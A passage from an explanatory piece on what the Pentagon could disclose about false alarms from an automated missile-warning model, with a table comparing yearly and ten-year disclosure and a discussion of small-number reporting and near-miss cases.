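| General cause | Yes, as "harmless real object" | Yes, including the type of rocket |
| Highest conference and any movement of forces | Yes, in the totals | Yes |
| Date and duration | No | Yes |
| The officer's reason for the override | No | Yes, in summary |
| How engineers changed the software | No | In general terms |
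| Sensor settings, the alert level and the model itself | No | Probably not, if related equipment is still in use |
| The officer's name | No | Only with the officer's consent |

Even a yearly total can reveal details of individual incidents. If the Pentagon reported exactly one false alarm from a harmless rocket, a country that had launched only one unusual rocket that year could guess that its launch had caused the alarm. Health agencies often withhold very small numbers for a similar reason, and the Pentagon could give a range such as "fewer than five".

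Requiring disclosure after ten years is a compromise. The Pentagon would probably have replaced the model several times by then, but warning satellites can stay in service longer. Under such a rule, the public would have learned about the alarm of 28 May 1980 in 1990 instead of 2012.

The yearly total would still leave out the weather-satellite rocket that scored 0.7, because it triggered no warning. At the end of each year, engineers could find such cases by comparing the scores of all known harmless launches, including those that never appeared on an officer's screen.
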